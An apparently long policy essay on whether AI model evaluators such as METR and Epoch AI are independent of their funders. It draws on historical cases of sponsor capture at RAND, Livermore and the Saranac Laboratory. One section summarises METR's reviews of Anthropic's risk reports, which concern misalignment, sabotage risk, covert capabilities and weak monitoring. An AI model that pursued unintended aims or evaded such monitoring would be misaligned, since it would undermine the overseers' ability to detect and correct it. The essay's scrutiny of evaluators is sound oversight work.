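METR has tightened its funding policy over time. *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, an undated post on a forum for effective altruists, said METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, but would exclude senior decision-makers and keep such gifts below half of its funding. By March 2026, METR described a stricter policy that ruled out money from AI companies, their executives, and people it worked with directly on major decisions about risk. It said it was even stricter in practice and had turned down some donations, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say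 they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*.

METR states in *Why donate?* that it currently cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees." The words "at the direction of" prevent an employee from giving through a charitable fund. METR says it protects its independence by relying on a wide range of donors. The donors it names include several foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, Britain's AI Security Institute, and the Audacious Project, which gave METR its first large institutional funding. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

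The rule costs METR money it could use. It competes with AI companies for researchers, and the same forum post described its hiring as partly limited by its fundraising because the companies' pay was rising so fast. The $71 million in commitments METR reported in August 2026 suggests that it can now afford to be strict. A smaller evaluator might have to choose between accepting money from Anthropic employees and having half as many staff.

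METR's policy of refusing the leading AI companies' money addresses only one of the reasons for distrust. Curi reported in September 2026 that some White House officials and AI executives still saw the existing evaluators as too closely tied to those companies.

METR still depends on the companies for the free computing it uses in evaluations, research and engineering. If a developer stopped providing free use of a public model, METR could presumably pay for it. But METR could not buy access to an unreleased model, and it cannot save up access the way it can save money.

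### One donor behind several evaluators

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is somewhat like a large federal sponsor in AI safety. It gave Redwood Research $36 million in November 2025, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Redwood was one of two main organizations that OpenAI brought in to analyze the attack on Hugging Face. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said organizations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support."

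Coefficient also gave about $22.7 million in October 2026 to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks what AI systems can do. Four other grants since March 2025 bring the total to about $34.6 million, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Unlike METR, Epoch accepts money from large AI developers. METR does not name Coefficient as a donor.

Coefficient has conceded that it holds "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and has urged others to donate and to correct its blind spots. Having several evaluators examine the same company is one of the better protections against bias, but this concentration weakens it. If one donor funds most of the evaluators, they may all avoid the same questions. The problem extends to the press, since Transformer, which reported Coefficient's admission, discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

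A dominant donor can have this effect without threatening anyone, by funding the groups whose approach it already likes while others stay small or never start. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, has publicly accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group to serve Anthropic's interests. The accusation proves little, because a donor may have many reasons to reject a campaign group. But a review of published evaluations could not settle the question either, because it would miss the evaluations that unfunded groups were never able to produce.

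### Donors with money in AI companies

Most of Coefficient's money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025), they also had a $500 million stake in Anthropic, which they moved into a nonprofit vehicle that is to reinvest the returns. In 2017 they gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit.

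Other donors have had stakes too. Anthropic announced in 2021 that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had led its first large funding round and that the other investors included Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. METR has received money from Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded, and on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for which Tallinn has been the main donor. The 2021 investments don't show what stake, if any, either man holds now.

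Bak-Coleman describes a chain in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, and the charities set up evaluators. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, the charity were called "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluators "Cleaner Futures." In his view, putting a nonprofit between an investor and an evaluator may not remove the investor's influence and certainly doesn't remove the appearance of it.

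He expects people to reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. That reply has some force, since Moskovitz and Tuna can't spend the returns on themselves. But a charity that holds Anthropic shares has more to give away when Anthropic does well, so an evaluator that relies on the charity has a slight financial reason to hope its report doesn't hurt the company.

How much this matters depends on the size of the stake. For Moskovitz and Tuna, $500 million is a small part of a fortune that Coacci puts at $20 billion, half of it already in their foundation. A bad report about Anthropic would hardly affect their ability to fund Redwood or Epoch. The donors' motives also weaken the oil comparison, because Coefficient was funding work on AI risk before Anthropic existed. They may have invested in a company they hoped would be safer, and people can be as reluctant to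 hear that they were wrong about such a hope as to lose money.

Anthropic's employees could soon be a larger source of money than Moskovitz and Tuna. The company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In March 2026, when the company was valued at $380 billion, Transformer estimated the pledges at about $37.8 billion. Anthropic's policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

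Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable is always risky, and that companies will find it hard to resist competitive pressure without a mechanism that covers the whole industry. Berger insists that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," though Smith reports that it is a favorite of Anthropic's executives. If those executives give through Coefficient, a ban like METR's would block gifts they direct to METR but might not block a grant that Coefficient's staff chose to make with the same money.

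A rule against every donor with a stake in AI would leave few large donors, since anyone with an ordinary stock portfolio owns some of the industry. Evaluators could more usefully publish the share of their income that comes from their largest donor and how many months they could operate without that donor, both of which are easy to calculate. Pooled payment, in which many companies pay into one fund, would deal with funding dependence more directly but needs someone to run the fund.

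### The dispute over philanthropic money at RAND

RAND, which had spent decades reducing its dependence on the Air Force, drew criticism over a private donor in 2023. That year it received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biological threats. In December, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, including a requirement that developers of the most powerful models report to the government. Critics objected that a donor with strong views about catastrophic risk had gained influence over policy through an organization known for neutral analysis.

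Open Philanthropy's gift was less than 5% of RAND's annual revenue of more than $300 million, but RAND's AI researchers relied on the money far more than the corporation as a whole did. Dependence should be measured for the team that writes the report, because a large organization can survive the loss of a donor and still close the team.

The reporting did not show that Open Philanthropy told RAND what to recommend. Open Philanthropy may have chosen to fund people who already agreed with it, and Coefficient's grants raise the same selection problem today. The Air Force had paid for studies of a bomber it wanted and got an answer it didn't like. That is less likely to happen to a donor who picks researchers for their views.

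On December 14, 2023, the day before Politico's report on Biden's executive order, leaders of the House science committee from both parties raised similar concerns about the government's own AI evaluator, the new AI Safety Institute. They wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology about how it would choose outside groups to fund through the institute. Politico reported that RAND was one of the groups under consideration. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

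RAND continued to accept philanthropic money for AI. It joined METR in Project Canary, which the Audacious Project funded. One commenter on elizabethbarnes's post welcomed the grant as a sign that METR could raise money outside effective altruism. The grant also gave RAND a funder other than Open Philanthropy, though critics had objected more to that donor's views than to RAND's need for its money.

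### Evidence from drug and device studies

None of these episodes shows how often funding changes findings. Medicine has much better evidence, because thousands of studies have tested drugs and medical devices, some funded by the manufacturer and some not. Andreas Lundh and colleagues compared the two groups in a review for Cochrane, an organization that combines the results of medical research. Their 2017 update drew on 75 papers, each examining a set of studies.

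Manufacturer-sponsored studies reported favorable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and favorable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies had favorable effectiveness results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

The sponsored studies scored no worse on the usual measures of quality and better on blinding, which means hiding from patients and doctors who is getting which treatment. Checking only the methods would therefore not have revealed the cause of the difference. It could come from earlier choices, such as testing a new drug against a weak competitor, or from leaving disappointing studies unpublished. Sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their results less often, which suggests that some of the bias enters when authors write up their findings.

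The review can't establish that sponsorship caused all of the difference, because sponsors weren't assigned to studies at random and companies may fund the drugs most likely to work. Still, the pattern is consistent enough that readers should be somewhat more skeptical of studies funded by the manufacturer.

The implications for AI evaluation are less clear. A drug company that sponsors a trial usually owns the product and often helps design the trial, whereas Transluce's donors have no formal say in its tests. The closest parallel is a developer that pays for an evaluation of its own model. METR and Transluce have not done paid evaluations for developers, so the figures of 1.27 and 1.34 do not measure their bias or that of other evaluators funded by gifts.

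It is also less clear which results favor an AI developer. A drug company wants its drug to work, but a developer may want a high score on a programming test to attract customers and a low score on a hacking test to avoid restrictions, even though the two tests measure related skills. As Curi notes, parts of today's evaluation systems grew out of efforts to market new models. Researchers studying bias would have to decide in advance which findings each developer would have preferred.

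No one could yet do such a study well, because there are too few comparable evaluations and too little information about who paid for them. Transluce has promised to label any paid evaluation and to require the developer to do the same. If other evaluators adopted this policy, researchers could compare paid and unpaid evaluations of the same models, as Lundh and colleagues did with drugs.

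## Sponsor capture

A sponsor has captured a study if, with the same evidence, the evaluator would have asked a different question or reported a different finding had the sponsor wanted a different answer. This can happen even when nobody gave an order and everyone involved was sincere. Comparing many drug trials can show that sponsors tend to get favorable findings, but it can't establish whether a sponsor influenced any one trial.

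### The signs of capture

Nobody can rerun a study with a different sponsor, so critics look for signs instead. Each sign can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Why it suggests capture | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsor narrows the question | A narrow question can exclude the answer the sponsor fears | Every study needs limits, and the sponsor may have a narrow decision to make |
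| The sponsor orders the study after deciding | The sponsor needs support more than advice | The law may require a study at that stage, as it did for the F-22 contract, and the decision may have been right |
| Dissenters lose their posts | Their colleagues learn to keep quiet | The dissenters may have been wrong, or may have left for other reasons |
| The sponsor promotes convenient findings | Money and attention go to analysts with welcome answers | The analysts may have reached those answers before they knew anyone would welcome them |

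A sponsor can also capture a center without any of these signs, if the analysts avoid awkward questions on their own.

Capture is easy to confuse with honest agreement, since captured and honest evaluators will both agree with the sponsor when it is right. The best way to tell them apart is to look at how the evaluator judged other cases, especially when the evidence went against the sponsor. Agreement is also more likely to be honest if someone with the opposite interest has reached the same conclusion from the same data.

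A laboratory may also become an advocate for an invention it has spent years on and exaggerate the invention's promise to a sponsor that has no strong view. Protecting the laboratory from the sponsor would not help, because the laboratory is influencing the sponsor. The sponsor needs a second opinion from people who don't work on the invention.

### RAND and the bomber bases

According to a later RAND report, RAND began a study in the summer of 1951 to answer questions from the Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters planners. The Air Force planned to send its medium-range bombers to overseas bases if war came, and wanted advice on choosing and building those bases. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician, and his colleagues thought this was the wrong question, because a base close to Soviet targets was also close to Soviet bombers. They asked instead how to base the whole force so that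 it could survive an attack and strike back at a reasonable cost.

*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), known as R-266, compared bases by their distances from the targets, from good entry points into enemy defenses, from their own supplies, and from the places where an enemy attack could start. It estimated how these distances together affected the cost of extending the bombers' range, the cost of supply, and the number of bombers lost in the air and on the ground. Moving a base forward made the flight cheaper but put more bombers at risk before they took off.

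RAND's analysts recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using overseas bases mainly to refuel them on the way. The Air Force largely accepted this, although it meant reversing its own plan. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, had asked RAND to speed up the first phase in 1952, and the analysts presented their findings at headquarters and at several commands.

This is close to the opposite of capture, because the analysts widened the question and gave the sponsor an answer it had not planned on. But the Air Force could accept the answer without giving up anything it valued highly. The study assumed that bombers would be the country's main nuclear force, and a finding that they were vulnerable could even help the Air Force argue for more tanker aircraft. Some historians also think the Air Force was already moving away from overseas bases. Wohlstetter himself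 did not want to abandon those bases. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, he told a general who had criticized him that he considered them "indispensable."

The case is therefore good evidence that RAND could disagree with the Air Force about how to use its bombers. It is weaker evidence that RAND could have told the Air Force it needed fewer of them. RAND's later doubts about the B-70 are better evidence of that.

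Two safeguards seem to have worked. The first was RAND's freedom to change the question the Air Force had asked. According to a history by RAND (1996), its founders believed that analysts should have ready access to the Air Force at all levels and "maximum freedom to set and pursue research goals." RAND has an interest in telling its history this way, but the basing study fits the description.

The second safeguard was the division of authority within the Air Force. The title page of Wohlstetter and colleagues lists the headquarters office for development planning as the monitor of RAND's contract, while the bombers belonged to Strategic Air Command. The people whose plan RAND was criticizing therefore did not control its contract, and RAND could take its case to officers who outranked them.

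### The Air Force and RAND's second sponsor

In the early 1960s the Air Force tried to limit how much work RAND did for the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara. Several former RAND analysts had joined McNamara's Pentagon, including Henry Rowen, who co-wrote the basing study. Air Force officers were losing arguments to people who used RAND's methods and could also hire RAND.

A sponsor's attempt to stop a research center from working for a rival client is a warning sign because it limits who can ask the center questions. If the Air Force had completely stopped RAND from working for others, RAND could still have answered the Air Force's questions honestly, but no one else could have asked it whether the Air Force needed a particular weapon.

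The Air Force also had a more respectable reason to object. It had built up RAND over fifteen years and given its analysts access to sensitive plans, and it could reasonably worry that they would use what they had learned to help the office that was cutting its budget. It may also have wanted more of the analysts' time, which does not necessarily mean it wanted different answers from them. The Office of Technology Assessment describes a recurring conflict between centers that tried to keep their research free and sponsors that wanted immediately useful results.

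The attempt failed in the long run. The center that RAND now runs for the Secretary of Defense's office grew out of a division whose work, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, went back at least to the 1960s. It helped that RAND was a separate corporation whose own trustees could decide whether to take another client, and that the second client outranked the first.

But a second sponsor makes independence harder to judge. McNamara opposed the B-70, so RAND's doubts about the bomber annoyed the Air Force but suited him. Those doubts are still evidence that the Air Force had not captured RAND, but they are weaker evidence that RAND would have disagreed with every powerful official who funded it.

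### Leon Gouré and Viet Cong morale

RAND's work in Vietnam is more troubling. In 1964 the Defense Department paid RAND to interview prisoners and defectors from the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, to find out what motivated them. Mai Elliott, who worked on the interviews in Saigon, describes the project in *RAND in Southeast Asia* (2010), which RAND published. The project's first leaders, Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell, found that the Viet Cong were disciplined and committed and would be hard to defeat.

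Leon Gouré, a RAND specialist on the Soviet Union, then took over. He refocused the project on the effects of American military operations, particularly bombing, and reported that the operations were damaging Viet Cong morale. He also thought many villagers blamed the Viet Cong for drawing the attacks. Gouré's briefings were popular with senior officials in Saigon and Washington, and McNamara supported expanding the project.

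Other RAND analysts who read the interviews disagreed. Konrad Kellen, who had worked on psychological warfare in the Second World War, concluded that the enemy's morale was not close to breaking. Critics inside RAND also thought Gouré chose his quotations selectively and drew conclusions too quickly. RAND replaced him as head of the project in 1967.

At least two of the signs of capture are present here. The project's question moved toward one that mattered greatly to the Air Force, and officials promoted the answer they liked. But Gouré may simply have believed what he said. He supported the war and air power, and a prisoner who describes his fear of bombing may be telling the truth. The interviews were also a poor sample that could have misled an honest analyst, because people who have surrendered or been captured may differ from those still fighting and may say what they think the interviewer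 wants to hear.

Both readings may be right, because a sponsor can capture an organization without changing any individual's mind. Gouré might have given the same briefings to a government that wanted to leave Vietnam. But that government would probably have paid more attention to Zasloff, Donnell or Kellen, and RAND might have had a pessimist running the project. The counterfactual test should therefore cover the choice of analyst as well as the analyst's conclusions.

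RAND kept the interviews, which let colleagues read the same evidence and challenge Gouré, but this safeguard worked slowly. RAND did not require a second analyst to read a sample of the interviews before Gouré briefed the people running the war, and officials had been hearing his optimistic account for about two years by the time RAND replaced him.

### Livermore and the X-ray laser

In the 1980s the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an FFRDC that the University of California ran for the Department of Energy, worked on a laser that would use a nuclear explosion to fire X-rays at enemy missiles. The laser was part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defense program. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped found the laboratory, and his colleague Lowell Wood promoted it to some of the government's most senior officials. Roy Woodruff, who oversaw the research,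 considered some of their claims "overly optimistic and technically incorrect."

GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) reconstructed the dispute from interviews and the laboratory's files. In December 1983, Teller wrote to George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, that three measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Woodruff drafted a letter to correct this, telling Keyworth that the agreement was only qualitative and that critical experiments remained. The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that Woodruff not send it, and he didn't. Batzel said that Keyworth was a physicist who knew Teller to be a "technical optimist."

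A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, about a far brighter laser called Super-Excalibur, which existed mainly as a theory. He said that one device the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down all of the Soviet Union's land-based missiles. Woodruff drafted another correction, calling such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely." Batzel again preferred that he not send it, this time because Woodruff had discussed the laser's budget, a matter Batzel thought should go through the Department of Energy.

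Woodruff resigned his post in October 1985 and later filed a grievance with the university alleging that Batzel had retaliated against him. In October 1987, the Los Angeles Times article *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* made the dispute widely known, including Woodruff's charge that Batzel knew Teller's information was inaccurate.

GAO found that Woodruff and the laboratory's other managers had made claims similar to most of those he disputed, so his blocked correction and departure are weaker evidence of capture than they first appear. About two weeks after drafting his first letter, Woodruff sent Keyworth and others a memorandum that described two of the three measurements as in "excellent quantitative agreement with predictions." The laboratory's official estimates of when it could build the original, less powerful laser also roughly matched Teller's, although they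 assumed more funding than the laboratory received. Soon after Teller's letters about Super-Excalibur, Woodruff and other managers began including its brightness goal in their own presentations.

Batzel had not silenced Woodruff completely either. Woodruff met Keyworth in February 1984 and spent about two hours with Nitze a year later, going through Teller's letter in detail. But he left Nitze nothing in writing, and he never presented his objections to the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, or the CIA director, William Casey, who had also heard the claims.

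GAO's comparison treated the official statements as the standard and did not try to determine whether they were correct. If the whole laboratory was too optimistic, Teller would have looked reasonable by comparison. Some evidence suggests it was. Wood's 1985 briefing to Casey relied on test results that the laboratory later found to be wrong. An earlier GAO review (1986) called the laser a research program "with many unresolved issues." In February 1986, Batzel told a House committee that no data supported the claim about the desk-sized device.

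GAO also asked Livermore scientists who knew the program whether the disputed claims were accurate, and they disagreed with one another. Representative Pete Stark later asked GAO to retract the report, calling it misleading and biased, but GAO stood by it, according to The Scientist (1989).

The Department of Energy's own inquiry was less independent than GAO's. One of its two investigators, John Foster, had helped found Livermore and had directed it. The other, George Dacey, had been president of Sandia, another of the department's weapons laboratories. They concluded that Teller and Wood were optimistic but had spoken as individuals. Foster reported that the officials who heard the claims did not feel misled. That is only modest reassurance, because people who have been misled may not know it or want to admit it.

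Advocacy explains Teller's letters better than capture does. He was trying to persuade the government to support a weapon he believed in, and he would probably have tried at least as hard with a skeptical administration. Batzel's decisions are harder to classify. He might have let Woodruff send the corrections if the White House had been less enthusiastic about missile defense. But the reasons he gave, which concerned Keyworth's expertise and the proper route for budget requests, don't depend on what the White House wanted.

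Woodruff needed the right to send a written dissent to everyone who had received the original claim. Dacey thought that Batzel had acted within his authority, but conceded that the record would have been more complete if it had included more of Woodruff's views in writing. At the university's request, Livermore planned a written policy distinguishing the laboratory's official views from those of individual scientists. Under such a policy, Nitze would have known that Teller spoke only for himself, but not that the manager in charge disagreed.

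About a week after GAO published its report, Energy Secretary John Herrington responded to questions about Woodruff by warning weapons scientists not to disagree in public, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public". Even if the original problem was advocacy, such a warning from the sponsor could discourage other scientists from speaking up as Woodruff did.

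### The proposed missile defense institute

In 1986, while Livermore's managers were arguing about the laser, the Pentagon office in charge of the Strategic Defense Initiative proposed an FFRDC of its own, the Strategic Defense Initiative Institute, to help it design a missile defense system and judge contractors' work. The argument for the institute, as for the Aerospace Corporation, was that the companies able to give the advice also hoped to build the system.

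Members of Congress doubted that the institute could be independent of the office that paid for it. The Air Force would continue to exist if RAND persuaded it to cancel a bomber, but an institute devoted to missile defense could lose its purpose by concluding that missile defense would not work. Even staff with no ties to industry could have a strong reason to find that the program should continue.

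The alternatives had problems too. Dale and Moy report that during the earlier debate over Aerospace, GAO argued that the Air Force should hire its own technical staff, but a House committee rejected the idea. Government staff would have been no freer to criticize missile defense. As the Office of Technology Assessment points out, federal employees may find it hard to judge equipment that their own boss ordered. The office considers insulating a center from its customer at least as important as insulating it from industry.

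In November 1986, Congress required the Defense Department to report on the purpose and mission of any new center and then wait 60 days before paying for its operation. The department never opened the institute. In 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment listed ten Defense Department centers, all founded in 1984 or earlier.

A better design would have given the institute a sponsor with responsibilities beyond missile defense, such as the Secretary of Defense's office, and a promise of other work if the program ended. The staff could then have given an unfavorable answer without putting themselves out of work, though they would still have faced political pressure because the president wanted the program.

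### METR's reviews of Anthropic

AI developers can influence an evaluator without being its sponsor. Anthropic does not pay METR, but it decides what METR can see, so we can still ask whether METR would have reached a different conclusion if Anthropic had wanted one.

The most useful evidence is METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, 2026. In it, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"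 and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

METR's main reason for agreeing would no longer hold if Anthropic's models had stronger covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without being noticed, than Anthropic believes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this possibility among its limitations, although its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

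Some signs of capture are present in mild form. The question was narrow, because Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight." The review also came after the decision, since Anthropic had published its conclusion in August about models it already had in July. Both facts have ordinary explanations. Anthropic had engaged the reviewers before it offered METR employee-like access, and they could not review the report until Anthropic had written it.

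Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. An unused veto can still make reviewers cautious, but these reviewers severely criticized Anthropic's evidence and reported that unpublished material made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did. Reviewers anxious to please Anthropic would probably have left that out.

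The larger concern is that METR has repeatedly criticized Anthropic's arguments and then accepted its main conclusion. In October 2025, METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, though it had one main disagreement (METR, 2025). In March 2026, it reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 but found several supporting claims weak (METR, 2026).

METR's reasoning is clearest in a review from May. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, based partly on a survey about how people at the company used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no." METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion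 because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

This looks like honest agreement, because METR had reasons for its conclusion that did not come from Anthropic. METR also published its original review alongside a version updated for Anthropic's planned corrections, and recommended that readers use the original. Readers can compare the two to check whether Anthropic softened METR's judgment.

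A more suspicious reader could reply that Anthropic can easily tolerate criticism of its surveys as long as METR keeps telling the public that the risk is low. Customers, investors and regulators care most about the conclusion, and a company can quote it without the criticism. On this reading, METR is free to criticize the evidence but not to reject the conclusion.

In November, METR and Anthropic disagreed over Anthropic's early warning threshold, which counts against this reading. A company may have to act when a threshold is crossed, so the dispute concerned more than the quality of the evidence.

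### How much one critical report can show

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much readers should learn from a report like the one in October. Suppose a reader starts out 50% confident that an evaluator is independent rather than captured. Suppose also that an independent evaluator would criticize the evidence but accept the conclusion 60% of the time, and that a captured one would do so 40% of the time, since some criticism makes its approval more believable. After reading such a report, the reader should be 60% confident that the evaluator is independent.

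A report that rejected the company's conclusion would be much stronger evidence of independence. If independent evaluators wrote such a report 20% of the time and captured evaluators only 2%, a reader who was 50% confident that the evaluator was independent should become about 91% confident. But it would be a mistake to demand such a report as proof of independence, because if Anthropic's models did pose a low risk in July, an honest evaluator had to agree, and one that disagreed to look tough would be misleading the public.

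The October review shows that METR was willing to publish a harsh judgment of Anthropic's evidence while Anthropic held a veto, and that Anthropic let it do so. It can't show what METR would do if it thought the risk was high, or whether Anthropic would then use its veto. It also doesn't answer Gyges's objection about revocable authority, because Anthropic could tolerate several critical reviews and still end METR's access after a more damaging one.

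If METR agrees with a future claim of low risk, its agreement would be more informative if it had published, before seeing the evidence, which results would lead it to reject the claim. Readers could then check whether METR applied its own standard. A second evaluator with no prospect of further work at Anthropic could also apply that standard to the same evidence before anyone relied on METR's conclusion. Kellen did a similar check when he reread the interviews behind Gouré's briefings, but only after people had relied on the briefings.

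## Control over what may be published

If a company decides how much of an evaluator's report people get to read, the public can be misinformed even when the evaluator's conclusion is honest. This power, called editorial control, is usually divided into separate rights. For example, a contract may let a company cut a paragraph but not block a whole report. Some of these rights can leave readers much more misinformed than others.

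### Five powers and how much each can mislead

The table ranks five powers that a sponsor or an evaluated party may hold, starting with the one that can mislead a reader most.

| Power | What its holder can do | What happens to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid describing the limits of the work | Stop the evaluator from mentioning cuts, missing evidence or refused requests | Takes a partial report for a complete one |
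| Veto | Stop a report from appearing | Sees only the reports the holder could tolerate |
| Redact | Remove passages or data | Cannot check the conclusion, but can allow for this if the report marks the cuts |
| Forbid naming the funder | Hide who paid | Does not know to be skeptical |
| Delay | Hold a report back for a time | May learn of a finding too late to act on it |

A ban on describing limits comes first because readers can allow for a gap only if they know about it. Readers who know that a company withheld its data on hacking will not take the report as reassurance about hacking, but without that notice the same report looks complete. The ban also hides any use of the other four powers.

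A veto can distort a body of evidence even when every published report is accurate. Suppose ten laboratories test a product, six find it harmful, and the manufacturer blocks five of those six reports. Readers then see four favorable reports and one unfavorable one, although most of the laboratories found harm. An evaluator who fears a veto may also leave out the most damaging findings to get the rest published.

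The order of the last three is more debatable. Redaction is arguably worse than hiding the funder because it can remove the finding itself. Delay usually does the least harm, but if it pushes a report to even a week after an irreversible decision, it has the same effect on that decision as a veto.

### The Saranac Laboratory and the asbestos companies

The Saranac Laboratory, a nonprofit in Saranac Lake, New York, began by studying tuberculosis and became a leading center for research on diseases caused by dust. By the 1930s, workers were suing asbestos manufacturers over asbestosis, lung scarring caused by inhaling asbestos fibers. In November 1936, Johns-Manville and several other asbestos companies agreed to pay the laboratory's director, Leroy Gardner, to study how asbestos affects animals.

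Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at Johns-Manville, set out the terms in a letter, writing that the results "will be considered the property of those who are advancing the required funds" and that the companies would decide "whether, to what extent and in what manner they shall be made public." If they chose to publish, Gardner would first have to submit his manuscript for their approval. David Lilienfeld reconstructed the episode in *The Silence* (1991), a history of the asbestos industry's part in early cancer research.

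These terms let the companies block publication, cut whatever they wanted, and control the timing. They gave Gardner no right to tell readers about any of this.

In 1943 Gardner, who had not set out to study cancer, sent Brown an outline of his findings. In one group, nine of eleven mice (81.8%) had developed lung tumors after breathing long-fiber asbestos dust for 15 to 24 months. Gardner wrote that the question of cancer now seemed "more significant than I had previously imagined."

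Gardner also doubted the experiment. Eleven mice is a very small group, and some strains of mice often develop lung tumors without breathing any dust. He had designed the work to study scarring, so he had not chosen the mice or the comparison animals with cancer in mind. He considered the result suggestive and wanted to repeat the experiment with mice whose susceptibility he knew. The National Cancer Institute refused to fund the repeat, and he died in October 1946 with the report unfinished.

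Gardner's colleagues prepared a draft from his work. In late 1948, representatives of the sponsoring companies agreed that its references to cancer and tumors had to be removed. Gardner's successor, Arthur Vorwald, and two colleagues published the study in January 1951 as a paper on experimental asbestosis. They left out the mouse tumors and did not disclose that the sponsors had removed a finding.

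Gerrit Schepers, who later directed the laboratory, described the tumors and their omission in a 1995 chronology of its cancer research. He wrote it more than forty years after the events, so his memory of conversations deserves some caution, but Brown's letter and the published paper don't depend on it.

Other laboratories need to hear about even a weak result on a possible carcinogen, because they can repeat the experiment. The companies could have argued that the mouse result was too weak to publish, and Gardner's doubts lend that some support, but a paragraph giving the number of mice and those doubts would have misled nobody. The companies' terms also made it impossible to tell a scientific judgment from a commercial one, because those judging the evidence stood to lose from its publication.

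It is hard to say how much the deletion delayed knowledge of the danger. Doctors had been reporting lung cancer in asbestos workers since the 1930s. In 1955 the British epidemiologist Richard Doll published a study of 113 long-serving workers at an English asbestos factory. He found 11 deaths from lung cancer, when he would have expected about one. The factory's owner, Turner & Newall, tried to stop him from publishing, but it had no contract that made the results its property, and he published anyway.

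### OpenAI's unnamed role in FrontierMath

A funder can also hide its involvement. In November 2024, Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for measuring AI models. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but their agreement barred Epoch from revealing this until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model.

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark on which earlier models had scored no more than about 2%. Epoch added an acknowledgment of OpenAI's support to its paper the same day. Few people noticed until January 2025, when a post on the forum LessWrong complained that mathematicians had written problems for the benchmark without knowing who was paying. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized and wrote that "in hindsight we should have negotiated harder" for the right to tell the mathematicians.

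Hiding the funder's name also hid the more important fact that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch had only a verbal promise that OpenAI would not train models on them, and was holding back a separate set of problems for its own testing. A reader who knew all this in December would have wanted an independent score before believing OpenAI's.

When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the company had tested a different version of the model, with more computing power and on a different selection of problems. Epoch's lead mathematician had also said he believed OpenAI's original score was legitimate. But Epoch might have avoided much of the suspicion if it had been free to name its sponsor in November.

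The mathematicians also complained that the secrecy took away their choice about whether to help OpenAI, which some of them might have refused to do. A ban on naming the funder can therefore mislead an evaluator's contributors as well as its readers.

### How federal research centers release their reports

The restrictions on what federal research centers may publish are much more visible. People in the field know that a center's sponsor reviews its reports, and a report's cover normally states who may read it.

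A standard Defense Department contract clause bars contractors from releasing even unclassified information about their work without written approval, with exceptions such as fundamental research. The sponsor reviews a report for classified or other sensitive material, then assigns it a distribution statement. Statement A allows anyone to read the report. Statement B limits it to federal agencies, C to federal agencies and their contractors, D to the Defense Department and its contractors, and E to the department alone. Under Statement F, the office that controls the document decides each request. The sponsor has to give a reason and a date for most of these limits.

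The department has allowed its offices to restrict test results on commercial products or military hardware if releasing them might unfairly help or hurt the manufacturer. This protects a company from a rival quoting one bad test out of context, but it also means that the public may never see an unfavorable evaluation, even when nothing in it is secret.

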